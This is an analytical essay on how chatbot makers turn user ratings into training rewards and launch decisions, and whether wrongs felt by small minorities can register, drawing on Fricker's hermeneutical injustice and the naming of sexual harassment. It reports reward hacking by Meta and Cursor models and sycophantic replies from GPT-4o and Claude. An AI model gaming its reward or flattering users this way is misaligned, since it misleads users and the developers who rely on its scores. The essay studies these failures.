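# Aggregate User Feedback in AI Training and the Moral Concepts of Small Minorities

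## How user reactions enter the training of a language model

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece. It is first trained to predict what comes next in a huge body of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI run on such models. Their makers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) collect users' reactions to the replies, use some of these reactions to train later versions, and consult them when deciding which version to launch. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT in April 2025. No staff could consider that many people's reactions one at a time, so most reactions reach the model's makers as an aggregate feedback signal, a number computed from many users' reactions that no longer shows who reacted or why.

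Such a number is enough for many purposes. If a recipe leaves out the salt, nearly everyone who cooks from it will be annoyed, and the score will fall. A harder case is a wrong that only a few users feel and that they have only just put into words or cannot yet describe. Whether such a wrong can affect the score, and through it the model, depends on what a company records, how it turns those records into a score, and how it uses the score.

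Companies record several kinds of user reactions. Thumbs data are users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks on single replies. In a preference comparison, a person chooses the better of two replies to the same prompt, as when ChatGPT shows two versions of a cover letter side by side and the user picks one. Usage data are records of behavior that a company reads as signs of how satisfied users are. A user who asks for the same answer again was presumably unhappy with it, and one who comes back the next day presumably was not, but the company has inferred these judgments from behavior.

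### From a pretrained model to a chatbot

A language model that has only been pretrained can continue a text but is a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into a useful one, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes that company's process. OpenAI first fine-tunes the pretrained model on a broad set of answers written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates each reply, and an update makes the highly rated replies more likely and the poorly rated ones less likely. The company repeats this over many prompts.

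The reward signals measure different things. OpenAI lists whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its Model Spec (the document in which it sets out how its models should behave), and whether users like them. In the simplest case the total reward is a weighted sum:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

Each r is one signal's rating of the reply, and each w is the weight the company gives that signal. OpenAI stresses that the choice of signals and their relative weights shapes the model's final behavior, but it does not publish the weights. Meta published one set in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). It gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, then added a signal from users' reactions at 0, 0.1 or 0.3 to test its effect. Meta applied each signal to its own set of prompts, so the sum holds over the training run as a whole and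 not for each reply.

### Turning reactions into a score

People can't rate every reply that a model writes during training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, on human judgments until it can score any reply. Training a language model to produce replies that a reward model scores highly is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

The standard recipe starts from preference comparisons and uses a formula that statisticians know as the Bradley-Terry model. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, every item has a hidden strength p greater than zero, and people's choices are a noisy reflection of these strengths. The chance that a judge prefers A to B is A's share of the combined strength, p(A)/(p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score r turns this into

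P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two replies with equal scores should split the judges evenly. With a one-point lead, reply A should win about 73 percent of the time, and with a two-point lead, about 88 percent. Training adjusts the reward model's scores until the formula's predictions roughly match the choices people made. If three judges in four prefer A, the gap settles near 1.1 points. Because the formula has one score for each reply and no term for the judge, the scores record disagreement only as a smaller gap.

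Thumbs data do not come in pairs, and there are two common ways to handle this. One is to train a classifier that predicts the click. Han and colleagues did so with the heart emoji, or "Love Reaction", that users of Meta AI can attach to a reply. Only about one in a thousand of the model's messages gets a heart, so the team built a training set of a million examples in which one in ten had one. Each example is labeled 1 if the reply got a heart and 0 if not. A 0 can therefore mean that the user disliked the reply, felt wronged by it, or, far more often, simply read on. The classifier also tended to score proper refusals low, since people rarely give a heart to a reply that turns them down. Filtering the data hardly helped, and the team relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the problem.

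The other way uses no reward model. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns directly from labels of "desirable" and "undesirable". It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. The method first measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely the model in training is to give a reply than the starting model was. It then subtracts a reference point, the model's average drift from the starting model, and passes the result through an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends. Training raises the resulting value for desirable replies and lowers it for undesirable ones. Separate weights for the two labels compensate when one is more common than the other.

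In the team's experiments, this approach matched or beat a leading method for paired data on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. With one 7-billion-parameter model, it still performed better after the team discarded 90 percent of the desirable examples. Most of the labels came from research datasets of preference comparisons, which the team had split into individual examples. These datasets are much cleaner than clicks from a live product.

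Because the curve is flat at its ends, an example whose label clashes strongly with what the model has already learned has almost no effect on the next update. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider this an advantage, because real feedback is noisy and many such labels are mistakes, but they concede that the method may also ignore examples that are necessary but hard to learn. The method can't distinguish a sincere but unusual thumbs-down from an accidental one. They also prove that when people disagree about which of two replies is better, the method at its default settings shifts the model toward the reply the majority prefers.

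### How hard the training pushes

Reward is only half of what training maximizes. A model that chased the score alone could drift into text that scores well and reads badly, even ungrammatically, and so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, meaning the model as it stood after fine-tuning:

average reward − (1/β) × distance from the starting model

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. Beta (β) is the strength of optimization: the larger it is, the less the penalty counts and the further the model may travel in pursuit of reward. (Ethayarajh and colleagues write beta in front of the penalty, so that their beta is the inverse of this one and a large value means weak optimization.)

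The objective has an exact solution, in which the probability of a reply is proportional to its probability in the starting model multiplied by exp(β × reward). Suppose that two replies begin equally likely and that 62 percent of judges prefer the first, which corresponds to a gap of half a point in reward. With β at 1, the trained model gives the first reply 62 percent of the time, matching the judges' split. With β at 10, it amplifies this mild preference and gives the first reply about 148 times as often as the second.

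Han and colleagues measured a similar effect on a single reward signal when they gave it more weight. At a weight of 0.1 on hearts, live users left 9.7 percent more of them than with the baseline model, and the helpfulness score fell by 4 percent. At 0.3, users left 28 percent more hearts and the score fell by 16 percent. The replies grew more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, and the model said goodbye more often. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as others to get one. The share of replies with the word rose from 0.72 percent in the baseline model to 2.0 percent at the lower weight and 2.8 percent at the higher. In one conversation, the user typed gibberish and the most heavily optimized model answered with a farewell, turn after turn. Engineers call this reward hacking, which means that the model raises its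 score through a surface feature that happened to accompany approval in the data.

### Reward, launch test and monitoring

Reactions can also affect a model without entering its training. Before a launch, developers run A/B tests, in which they give two versions to random groups of users and compare the groups' average reactions. OpenAI runs these tests with a small number of users, after its own evaluations and expert trials, and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. GitHub trains dozens of candidate models a month for its coding assistant, Copilot, and tests every one offline, with its own staff and then in an online A/B test.

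Users are assigned to model versions at random, so a difference between the groups that is too large to be luck must come from the model. How large it must be depends on how many people react. In Meta's test, each group saw at least a million prompts, and the baseline received about 1,000 hearts per million. The milder of the two new versions received about 1,097. This increase was barely distinguishable from chance, with a 95 percent confidence interval from under 1 percent to nearly 19 percent. The calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one person may send dozens, so the true margin is probably wider. A change of thirty or forty hearts per million would have been too small to detect. Han and colleagues also split the overall result by topic and found the biggest gains in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

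An A/B test evaluates a new version as a whole. A user who likes its wit but resents one of its habits contributes a single blended reaction, and the company releases or withholds the entire version. Han and colleagues suggest a cheaper test of the same type. Scores from their heart-predicting model on 10,000 fixed prompts correlated at 0.95 with the actual change in hearts across ten earlier versions, so a company could reject a candidate before any user tried it. They warn that the score mostly captures positive tone and should not decide a release alone.

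Developers monitor a model after they release it. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a GPT‑4o update and spent two days watching early usage and internal signals, including user feedback. It then withdrew the update, which flattered users in a way that launch tests had not caught. Monitoring has no fixed formula, so a person can read what users wrote.

### What companies disclose about their practice

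Meta and Cursor, the maker of a code editor, have described training on live reactions in the most detail. In addition to Meta's work on hearts, *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes how the company developed its social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger over 15 generations, using data from real traffic and reward models that estimate engagement. Meta ran seven-day A/B tests on the deployed versions between July 2024 and April 2025. Seven of eight new models raised engagement over the baseline, the best of them by 8.8 percent in breadth and 19.4 percent in depth. Meta chose hearts as a signal out of a similar concern for engagement. In its data, a rise of ten percentage points in a new user's heart ratio was associated with 8 percent higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5 percent for thumbs-up.

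Cursor updates its Tab model much faster. Tab suggests the next edit as a programmer types, and handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25 on average, so making a suggestion is better than showing nothing only when p is above 0.25. Releasing a new version and gathering the data for the next step took Cursor 1.5 to 2 hours. Jain called this unusual, since most other providers trained on fixed datasets or used paid labelers, and released a model every few months.

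By March 2026 Cursor was doing the same with Composer, its larger coding model, and could ship a new version as often as every five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues. Their tests measure how often the model's edits stay in the code and how often users send a dissatisfied follow-up. Composer, too, learned to hack its reward. It began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it didn't write. The engineers noticed only because they were monitoring how often it made edits.

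OpenAI has confirmed less, but it stated in April 2025 that it trains its models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and an update it withdrew that month had added a reward signal based on them. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* describes a router that picks which model answers a query and was continuously trained on several signals: when users switch models, how often they prefer a response, and measured correctness. Four months after launch, OpenAI removed the router for free users and its cheapest subscribers. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* relays a WIRED report in which an unnamed source said that slow answers had been reducing the number of daily users. OpenAI itself cited feedback that these users preferred the standard chat. The removal also meant that their messages showing signs of psychological distress were no longer routed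 to better-suited models, although OpenAI maintained that the new default model scored better on safety benchmarks.

For the rest, the sources are data policies, which state what a company may do. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* allows training on individuals' conversations unless they opt out. Even after opting out, a user who clicks thumbs up or down may have the entire conversation used for training. OpenAI excludes business customers' data by default. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* allows training on ordinary chats if the user permits it. When a user clicks thumbs up or down, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may also train on it. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* ties training to a setting called Keep Activity, but users who turn it off and then submit feedback still send Google up to 24 hours of chats,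 which trained reviewers read and Google keeps for up to three years.

The stored record thus contains much more than the click, including whatever the user wrote before and after it. But Anthropic detaches feedback from the user's ID before using it and does not combine it with that person's other conversations, and Google disconnects reviewed feedback from the account. Both steps protect privacy, but they also make it harder to notice when the same forty people keep objecting to the same thing, unless this is evident from the conversations themselves.

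None of the three policies specifies what share of clicks is used in training, how often models are trained on them, or how much weight they carry against other signals. The policies also don't specify whether a given thumbs-down is ever used to train a reward model or is only counted in internal metrics. OpenAI's two accounts of the April 2025 update don't specify whether its later models kept the thumbs-based reward, or at what strength.

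## Minority moral concepts and what it means for a wrong to register

Users can complain of a wrong most easily when they have a word for it, but people sometimes have no word for what someone is doing to them. In *Epistemic Injustice*, the philosopher Miranda Fricker (2007) called this hermeneutical injustice, the disadvantage of having an important experience that people do not yet have the shared concepts to understand. Her best-known example is a woman who left a job at Cornell University in the 1970s and could not explain why to the state of New York.

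### Carmita Wood and the naming of sexual harassment

Carmita Wood, a 44-year-old mother of four, was administrative assistant to a Cornell professor. *Hermeneutical Injustice* (Falbo, 2022), retelling the case from Fricker's book, describes how he would jiggle his crotch as he passed her desk and brush against her breasts while reaching for papers. Cornell refused to transfer her, according to Time. The strain made her physically ill, and she resigned. When she applied for unemployment benefits, she had to state why she had quit, and she gave "personal reasons". The state's unemployment service judged her reasons "personal" and "non-compelling" and denied her claim, according to *Working Women Join to Fight Sexual Exploitation* (Farley, Meyer and Sauvigné, 1975), a press release about her appeal.

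Wood took her case to Cornell's Human Affairs Program, where Lin Farley taught a course on women and work. Baker (2005), in *How Did Diverse Activists in the Second Wave of the Women's Movement*, describes how Farley, finding little to assign on the subject in the autumn of 1974, had the women in the class talk about their own jobs. Every one of them had quit or lost a job at least once because of how men behaved toward her. Karen Sauvigné, who worked with Farley, recalled that none of them had ever told anyone. After Wood brought her case, Farley, Sauvigné and Susan Meyer planned a speak-out, a meeting where women describe wrongs they have suffered, and coined the term "sexual harassment" while preparing the publicity. The speak-out, held on May 4, 1975, drew 275 women, about twenty of whom testified. "What he did had a name," Farley later recalled of the day, as quoted in History News Network's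 *Until 1975, ‘Sexual Harassment’ Was the Menace With No Name*.

Accounts differ over the dates. Fricker has since placed the case in the late sixties, but the press release, dated April 3, 1975, describes Wood's appeal as current. Gender Equalities at 50's *Sexual harassment* traces the term to the class discussions of 1974. According to Baker, the subject came up then, and the phrase followed in the spring.

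The women had lacked more than a name. Wood could describe what men did, and in the press release she lists pinching, rubbing and leering and calls them as intolerable as poor lighting or insufficient ventilation. The comparison makes the touching a working condition, for which an employer is responsible, whereas on the claim form it had been a private matter between her and one man. Farley's 1978 book defined sexual harassment as unsolicited "male behaviour that asserts a woman's sex role over her function as a worker", which groups a range of acts by their effect on a woman's position at work.

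In *Epistemic Injustice and the Preservation of Ignorance*, Fricker (2016) attributes the gap to unequal influence over a society's shared concepts. She calls the pool of concepts that nearly anyone can use and expect others to understand the collective hermeneutical resource. Groups with more power contribute more to it. A group without a fair chance to contribute is hermeneutically marginalized, and its members are more likely to need a concept the pool lacks when explaining something to an employer, a police officer or a jury. Prejudice widens the gap. When hearers discount a speaker's word because of who she is, which Fricker calls testimonial injustice, reports and ideas that might have enriched the pool never reach it. The gap can arise without anyone being to blame. The professor also lacked a concept for what he was doing, but the gap worked in his favor, so it was not an injustice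 to him.

### From the speak-out to the Supreme Court

Some women had gone to court before the term existed. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans race and sex discrimination in employment, and between 1974 and 1976 six federal district courts issued written opinions on whether it covered a boss's sexual advances. Five ruled that it did not. Defendants described the advances as bad manners or misunderstandings, and judges called the problem personal and isolated, much as the unemployment service had done with Wood.

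The earliest of these opinions, in a case brought by Paulette Barnes, dates from August 1974. Barnes, Diane Williams and Margaret Miller, three of the six plaintiffs, were African American. According to Baker, Barnes and Miller first complained of both race and sex discrimination, and the women's familiarity with civil rights law led them to use precedents on racial harassment. They had built much of the concept of sexual harassment from that of racial harassment before anyone in Ithaca coined the phrase. This complicates Fricker's example, because a concept can be missing from one office or town while people elsewhere already have most of it.

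Williams won the first favorable ruling in April 1976, and in July 1977 a federal appeals court sided with Barnes. Women in mining and construction then widened the concept. The early lawsuits concerned supervisors who made a job depend on sex, but these women also objected to supervisors and coworkers who made the workplace hostile. After congressional hearings in late 1979, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the agency that enforces Title VII, issued guidelines in 1980 that covered both forms. (Baker gives 1981 as the year of their final adoption.) The Supreme Court first ruled that both violated Title VII in *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson* in 1986, eleven years after the speak-out.

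### When a concept is missing, ignored or crowded out

Fricker calls Wood's predicament the maximal case, in which the person cannot make full sense of the experience even to herself. Another of Fricker's examples is Wendy Sanford, who had postnatal depression after giving birth in the 1960s and learned what it was in a forty-five-minute discussion with other women.

Fricker's critics pointed out that a marginalized group may understand its experience well, using concepts that outsiders do not share. Goetze calls this hermeneutical dissent in *Hermeneutical Dissent and the Species of Hermeneutical Injustice* (2018). Fricker credits Rebecca Mason (2011), Gaile Pohlhaus (2012), Kristie Dotson (2012) and José Medina with moving such cases to the center of the debate. Medina's *Imposed Silences and Shared Hermeneutical Responsibilities* (2013) offers a pluralistic account, in which it matters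 who is speaking to whom. In Falbo's summary, Pohlhaus describes people in dominant positions who refuse to adopt marginalized groups' concepts, and Dotson describes people who keep using prejudiced concepts after the group concerned has developed more accurate ones.

Two groups' vocabularies can be far apart. Fricker takes an example from Mike and Trevor Phillips, who wrote about the children of Caribbean immigrants in Britain after the Second World War. White Britons discussed whether the country would accept or reject the newcomers. The children didn't think acceptance was Britain's to give, because they were already citizens, and they understood the hostility they met as a question about their status. Their concept of a black British citizen was clear, but their listeners didn't share it.

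Fricker replies that her original account already had room for such cases. She notes that a couple of years after the first meetings, feminists readily named sexual harassment among themselves while employers did not yet understand the term. She and her critics still disagree about blame. Pohlhaus and Dotson locate the wrong in a refusal or a choice, so someone is responsible for it. Fricker sees hermeneutical injustice as structural, with no individual perpetrator. In her view, a hearer who resists a new concept out of self-interest is responsible only for that resistance. She also observes that a group may prefer to keep its concepts to itself, which can be a considered choice when explaining oneself is pointless or dangerous. The novelist Alice Walker, who grew up under segregation in the American South, recalled that her parents discussed white people as if they were the weather.

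Falbo adds a case in which no concept is missing. Everyone has the concept of a rapist, but many people picture a stranger or a monster. They also have the concept of a golden boy, who is athletic, privileged and admired. Brock Turner, a swimmer at Stanford University, sexually assaulted Chanel Miller while she was unconscious. The golden boy concept made it harder to see him as a rapist, and his father wrote to the judge about Turner's inner strength. A new word would not have helped Miller. Falbo concludes that naming a wrong is only part of the remedy, since a new concept has to compete with the ones already in use.

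In *Interpretive injustice*, Dominik (2025) describes a related failure, in which both sides use the same word but draw different conclusions from it. If a religious speaker talks of grace to a secular audience, an attentive listener who tries in good faith to summarize the speech will probably change its content, even if the speaker was fluent.

These failures would look different in a company's records. A user without the concept may leave only a click or a vague sentence. A user whose group has its own term for the wrong can write a precise complaint, but whoever reads it doesn't understand the term. When another concept crowds out the user's, the reader understands every word but decides that the complaint is about something else.

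### Wrongs, tastes and numbers

A minority moral concept picks out a wrong and is held or used by only a small share of the people concerned. A newly articulated wrong is one that the people who suffer it have only recently put into words. In May 1975, sexual harassment was a newly articulated wrong, and the concept of it was a minority one.

Some minority complaints are only about taste. If a few users dislike a chatbot's exclamation marks, the developer can let them turn these off without changing anything for anyone else. If they stopped minding, nothing would need fixing. A woman who accuses her supervisor of harassment, by contrast, is making a claim about how he may treat her and anyone else in her position. She can give reasons for it, others can dispute them, and she may turn out to be mistaken. If Wood had got used to the touching, the professor would still have been wronging her.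 Calling something a minority moral concept does not settle whether the minority is right, but it does mean that they are asking others to judge their complaint as well as accommodate it.

Being few is also different from being marginalized. Women were about half the population when Wood filled in her form, but they lacked influence over law, workplaces and public language. By contrast, Fricker's minimal case concerns a white, educated, middle-class man, Joe, the hero of Ian McEwan's novel *Enduring Love*. A religious fanatic is stalking him. Joe understands what is happening and could explain it to almost anyone, but none of the boxes on the police form fits his case. Dominik argues that members of dominant groups can also suffer wrongs of interpretation.

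The number of people who suffer a wrong, the number who have a concept for it, and how much power they have can therefore vary independently. In 1974 a great many women suffered sexual harassment, but very few had a concept for it. A wrong like this is easier to detect by counting reactions than one that affects forty people in the country, because it would produce many reactions, even if they were muddled.

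### Hermeneutical injustice and generative AI

Several philosophers and AI researchers have applied Fricker's idea to systems that generate text. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) names four forms of generative algorithmic epistemic injustice. Amplified and manipulative testimonial injustice extend Fricker's idea about whose word people believe, while hermeneutical ignorance and access injustice extend her idea about whose experience they can understand. The paper illustrates each form with real cases, many from multilingual settings. *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI* (Mollema, 2025) adds generative hermeneutical erasure, in which language models suppress differences between ways of knowing and so gradually wear away non-Western concepts. Mollema also considers workers in poorer countries wronged when they label data and judge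 models' answers without getting credit for the knowledge this takes.

Ramsoomair (2025) argues in *Pressing Matters* that models struggle to represent an experience that has not yet entered collective knowledge, because they learn from what people have already written. They also have no lived experience that would let them notice the missing concept. She fears that their smooth prose also removes what Medina calls epistemic friction, the clash of viewpoints through which people discover such gaps.

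Dogkas's August 2026 workshop paper, *Trustworthy AI and Mechanical Expressivism*, extends the charge to training on human judgments. Dogkas argues that generative models treat minority perspectives and rare patterns as statistical noise, and that RLHF makes this worse by penalizing outliers and rewarding agreement with the majority. This oversimplifies RLHF. The standard reward model gives a low score to replies that judges liked less than the alternatives, whether those replies are common or rare. The effect on a minority's concept depends on who the judges are and how the developer combines their choices.

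All these claims are conceptual. They define a type of injustice and give reasons to expect it. The measurements Ramsoomair cites concern something narrower. Sun and colleagues (2019), for instance, reported that sentiment-detection systems labeled sentences about women as angry more often than sentences about men. This is evidence of stereotyping, which can occur only when a system has a category and applies it badly. To measure a hermeneutical gap, a researcher would need to choose a concept that one group uses and most people do not, then check whether a model recognizes cases of it when users describe them in ordinary words. To attribute the gap to user feedback, the researcher would also need to compare versions of the model trained with and without that feedback.

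### What it means to register

To ask whether a wrong can get through, one needs a definition of getting through. A wrong registers in a company's feedback if it passes four steps:

1. **Expressed.** The wrong leads a user to do or write something that carries information about it.
2. **Recorded.** The company stores that information in a form it can later use.
3. **Told apart.** A person or a program distinguishes the complaint from other complaints.
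4. **Able to change the model.** The result can affect training, a launch decision or the model's instructions.

Wood's claim got as far as the third step. She gave a reason for leaving, and the state recorded it with everyone else's personal reasons. An official who counted the forms at the end of the year would have included hers in the total but could not have known it was there.

The Alliance Against Sexual Coercion, founded in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1976, found the same problem on a larger scale. According to Baker, it surveyed over 200 rape crisis centers and working women's groups that August. Every group that replied had received calls about sexual coercion at work, but few had any information on the subject and none had a program to help. Women had repeatedly described the wrong to sympathetic people, but their accounts had changed almost nothing about the help available.

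The fourth step requires only that the complaint be able to change the model. If a developer identifies the complaint, considers it and decides for good reasons to do nothing, the wrong has still registered. But if a company shortens all its chatbot's replies and a piece of harmful advice happens to disappear, that doesn't count as registering the wrong, because the users who objected to the advice had no part in its removal.

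### An assistant of 1974

The history of sexual harassment suggests a thought experiment in which a company offers an assistant like today's chatbots in 1974. The assistant has learned from everything in print at the time, and the company trains it further on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preference comparisons and usage data. A woman writes to it that her supervisor keeps touching her and that her employer has refused her a transfer, and she asks what she should do.

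The assistant would probably give the advice of its day: avoid being alone with him, try not to take offense, look for another job. A better reply would treat the touching as a wrong done to her as an employee and ask whether her colleagues have had the same trouble. The materials for such a reply existed, since Title VII was ten years old and Barnes had already sued, but they were scattered, and the assistant would have had few examples to learn from. Perhaps the woman would click thumbs up because the tone is kind, or thumbs down because something about the advice bothers her, but most likely she would just close the window. Her supervisor may also use the assistant and be satisfied with its advice on office manners.

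Her difficulty depends on the date. If she were writing in the summer of 1975 and had been at the speak-out, she could type "sexual harassment", but hardly anyone at the company would know what she meant. By 1978, the staff would have seen the phrase in magazines and on television. They might still classify her message as a misunderstanding, because the man she describes is a respected professor and doesn't fit their idea of a harasser.

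The example is biased in her favor because readers today know she was right. The company would have received her complaint along with many others that were sincere but mistaken, and would not have had hindsight to tell them apart.

### The argument

The case against aggregate feedback has five premises:

1. **Ratings do not express the wrong.** The woman's thumbs-down tells the company that she was dissatisfied and leaves out why.
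2. **Averaging outvotes the few.** Whatever her click expresses, the company blends it with the clicks of far more users who were content with similar advice.
3. **Existing categories misfile the complaint.** If she writes to the company, someone or something sorts her message under a heading that already exists, such as rudeness or relationship trouble.
4. **Detection thresholds drop small counts.** Companies investigate a pattern only when it is too large to be chance, and forty messages among millions are not.
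5. **Lowering the thresholds invites manipulation.** A system that reacts to forty sincere users will also react to forty accounts that one person controls.

A wrong cannot register through aggregate feedback alone if only a few users feel it and it is unnamed or newly named.

The premises concern two ways the wrong might reach the model, through scores or through counts of complaints. Either an uninformative click or an unfavorable average would be enough to keep scores from conveying the wrong, so a critic who thinks they can convey it has to answer both premises. Counts of complaints are also aggregate signals once the company has dropped the names and the wording. Without a heading of their own, forty complaints are scattered among several others, which makes them less likely to reach the threshold for investigation. Even under a single heading, they may be too few. To defeat the conclusion,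 the critic needs to show only that the wrong can reach the model in one of these two ways.

The premise about manipulation differs in kind from the others because it is a reply to the obvious proposal to make the system more sensitive. A company could do that and tolerate the resulting manipulation. "Cannot" in the conclusion therefore has to mean that the wrong cannot register without more manipulation than the company would accept. How much manipulation would result depends on how well the company can tell sincere users from organized ones.

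The word "alone" also limits the conclusion, because a company might still learn of the wrong by reading whole conversations, interviewing users, or hearing from journalists, researchers and courts. Sexual harassment became recognized in federal law through similar channels, as women sued their employers, spoke to the press and testified before Congress.

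## What a rating can and cannot express

Suppose three women write to the assistant of 1974 about supervisors who keep touching them, and each clicks thumbs down on the reply. One noticed that the reply gives the wrong deadline for claiming unemployment benefits. Another dislikes its syrupy tone. The third objects that it treats the touching as something for her to manage. If the company counts only clicks, it records all three objections identically.

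The information in a rating can be measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, so a thumbs-up or thumbs-down carries at most one bit, and less if one is more common than the other. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 563,612 rated interactions with Anthropic's Claude, of which 79.8 percent had a thumbs-up. These clicks carried about 0.73 bits each on average. Picking out one of three equally likely reasons for a thumbs-down would take another 1.58 bits.

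In practice, the reasons for a thumbs-down are not equally likely. If 600 of every 1,000 thumbs-downs concern errors, 395 concern tone and 5 concern a wrong, the chance that a given one concerns a wrong is 5 in 1,000, and the click itself does not raise it. Even if users who felt wronged clicked twice as often, the chance would be about 1 in 100.

Many clicks together can reveal more than a single click, because a reward model learns from the text of the replies as well as from the clicks. If replies that advise women to keep out of a supervisor's way reliably drew more thumbs-downs than other replies, the reward model could learn to score them lower without anyone needing a name for what is wrong with them. This is a serious objection to the first premise, but it assumes that the people wronged by the advice click thumbs down, and do so more often than other users.

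Ratings may fail in four ways to reflect a moral problem with a reply. A woman who lacks the relevant moral concept may approve of the reply. One who has it may give no feedback because she expects the company not to understand her. The advice may wrong someone who is not the user and so cannot rate the reply. The harm may also come only after the user has rated it.

### Who rates and who stays silent

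Users rate very few replies. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, sampled 372 regular users of a coding assistant inside Google, who rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns over nine weeks, or 0.6 percent. At that rate the average turn yields at most 0.06 bits of information, even counting the absence of a click. The researchers attribute the low rate to a lack of motivation, since rating a reply means interrupting one's work. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench*, found only 65 clicks on "dislike" in 40,000 sessions with a large Chinese assistant. Users of an AI tool that reviews research papers voted somewhat more often, upvoting 1.5 percent of its comments and downvoting 1.0 percent (*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, 2026).

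Sharma and colleagues note that the users who rate replies are self-selected, and suspect that they mostly rate replies that were notably helpful or notably bad. The share of thumbs-ups in their data rose from 72.8 percent in December 2024 to 83.7 percent in October 2025, which may reflect an improvement in Claude or a change in who was rating it.

Users also seem to praise and complain in different ways. Claude's users mostly clicked thumbs up, but when Google's programmers showed a mood in a follow-up message, it was negative about seven times as often as positive. Nam and colleagues suggest that users have more reason to write a correction than praise, because a correction can get them a better answer. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports that only 1.25 percent of user messages are positive feedback, because satisfied users often just leave. The products and their users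 differ, so the contrast is only suggestive.

A company may not know which groups are missing from its ratings. To protect privacy, the paper-reviewing tool's developers tracked only users' feedback. If researchers in one field had never voted, the developers could not have known it from the votes alone.

Some users have a reason to stay silent. Dotson (2011), in *Tracking Epistemic Violence, Tracking Practices of Silencing*, describes testimonial smothering, in which a speaker limits her testimony to what she thinks her audience is willing and able to take in. Dotson gives three conditions for it: speaking must be risky, the audience must have shown the speaker that it does not understand such matters, and this failure must come, or appear to come, from pernicious ignorance, a predictable ignorance that harms others.

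*Testimonial smothering and domestic violence disclosure in clinical contexts* applies the idea to patients who do not tell doctors, who might be able to help, about abuse at home. A clinic that counted disclosures would learn nothing about these patients. Joly Chock and Matheson, in *Silencing, Epistemic Injustice, and Epistemic Paternalism*, add that a speaker who smothers her testimony decides for her hearers, without asking them, what they are better off not hearing. On that view, a company may be missing complaints it would have wanted to receive.

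The woman of 1974 could meet all three conditions. She might lose her job if her employer found out, and the assistant has just told her to try not to take offense, which suggests that its makers know little about her situation. But people may be less guarded with a machine. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that users tell AI systems more than they tell people. Even so, she might confide in the chatbot about the touching at length and never complain that its reply was wrong. Google's programmers left 99.4 percent of turns unrated, and no one can tell from those turns how many users were satisfied, busy or holding back a complaint.

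### Approval of replies that may do harm

A user who lacks the concept for what is wrong with a reply may well click thumbs up. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, studied a related problem. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values. Transcripts rarely show a user's values, so the team mostly measured disempowerment potential, the risk of such an outcome. A conversation has this potential if it could lead the user to false beliefs, or if the user leaves moral judgments or value-laden decisions to the AI. Doctors have a similar potential to disempower patients, and whether they do depends on how they act.

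The team analyzed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025. A small model removed the plainly irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded the rest on a four-step scale from none to severe. More than 95 percent of its grades were within one step of a human's. This is a lenient test because the scale has only four steps, and the researchers warn against treating their rates as precise.

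Severe potential for false beliefs was the most common of the three types, at about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076 percent). At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Severe cases of the other two types each occurred in between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations. Moderate and severe cases of any type occurred in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1 percent of those about software development. In the severe cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or intelligence agencies were conspiring against them, declared partners "toxic" or "narcissistic", and wrote romantic messages that users appeared to send word for word.

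The team checked how users rated such conversations in a separate dataset of thumbs ratings from October 2024 to November 2025. Interactions with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-ups than the 79.8 percent for the dataset as a whole. This was true of all three types and consistent across subject areas. If these replies do harm, users are rating harmful replies favorably, and training on those ratings could amplify the users' taste for agreement.

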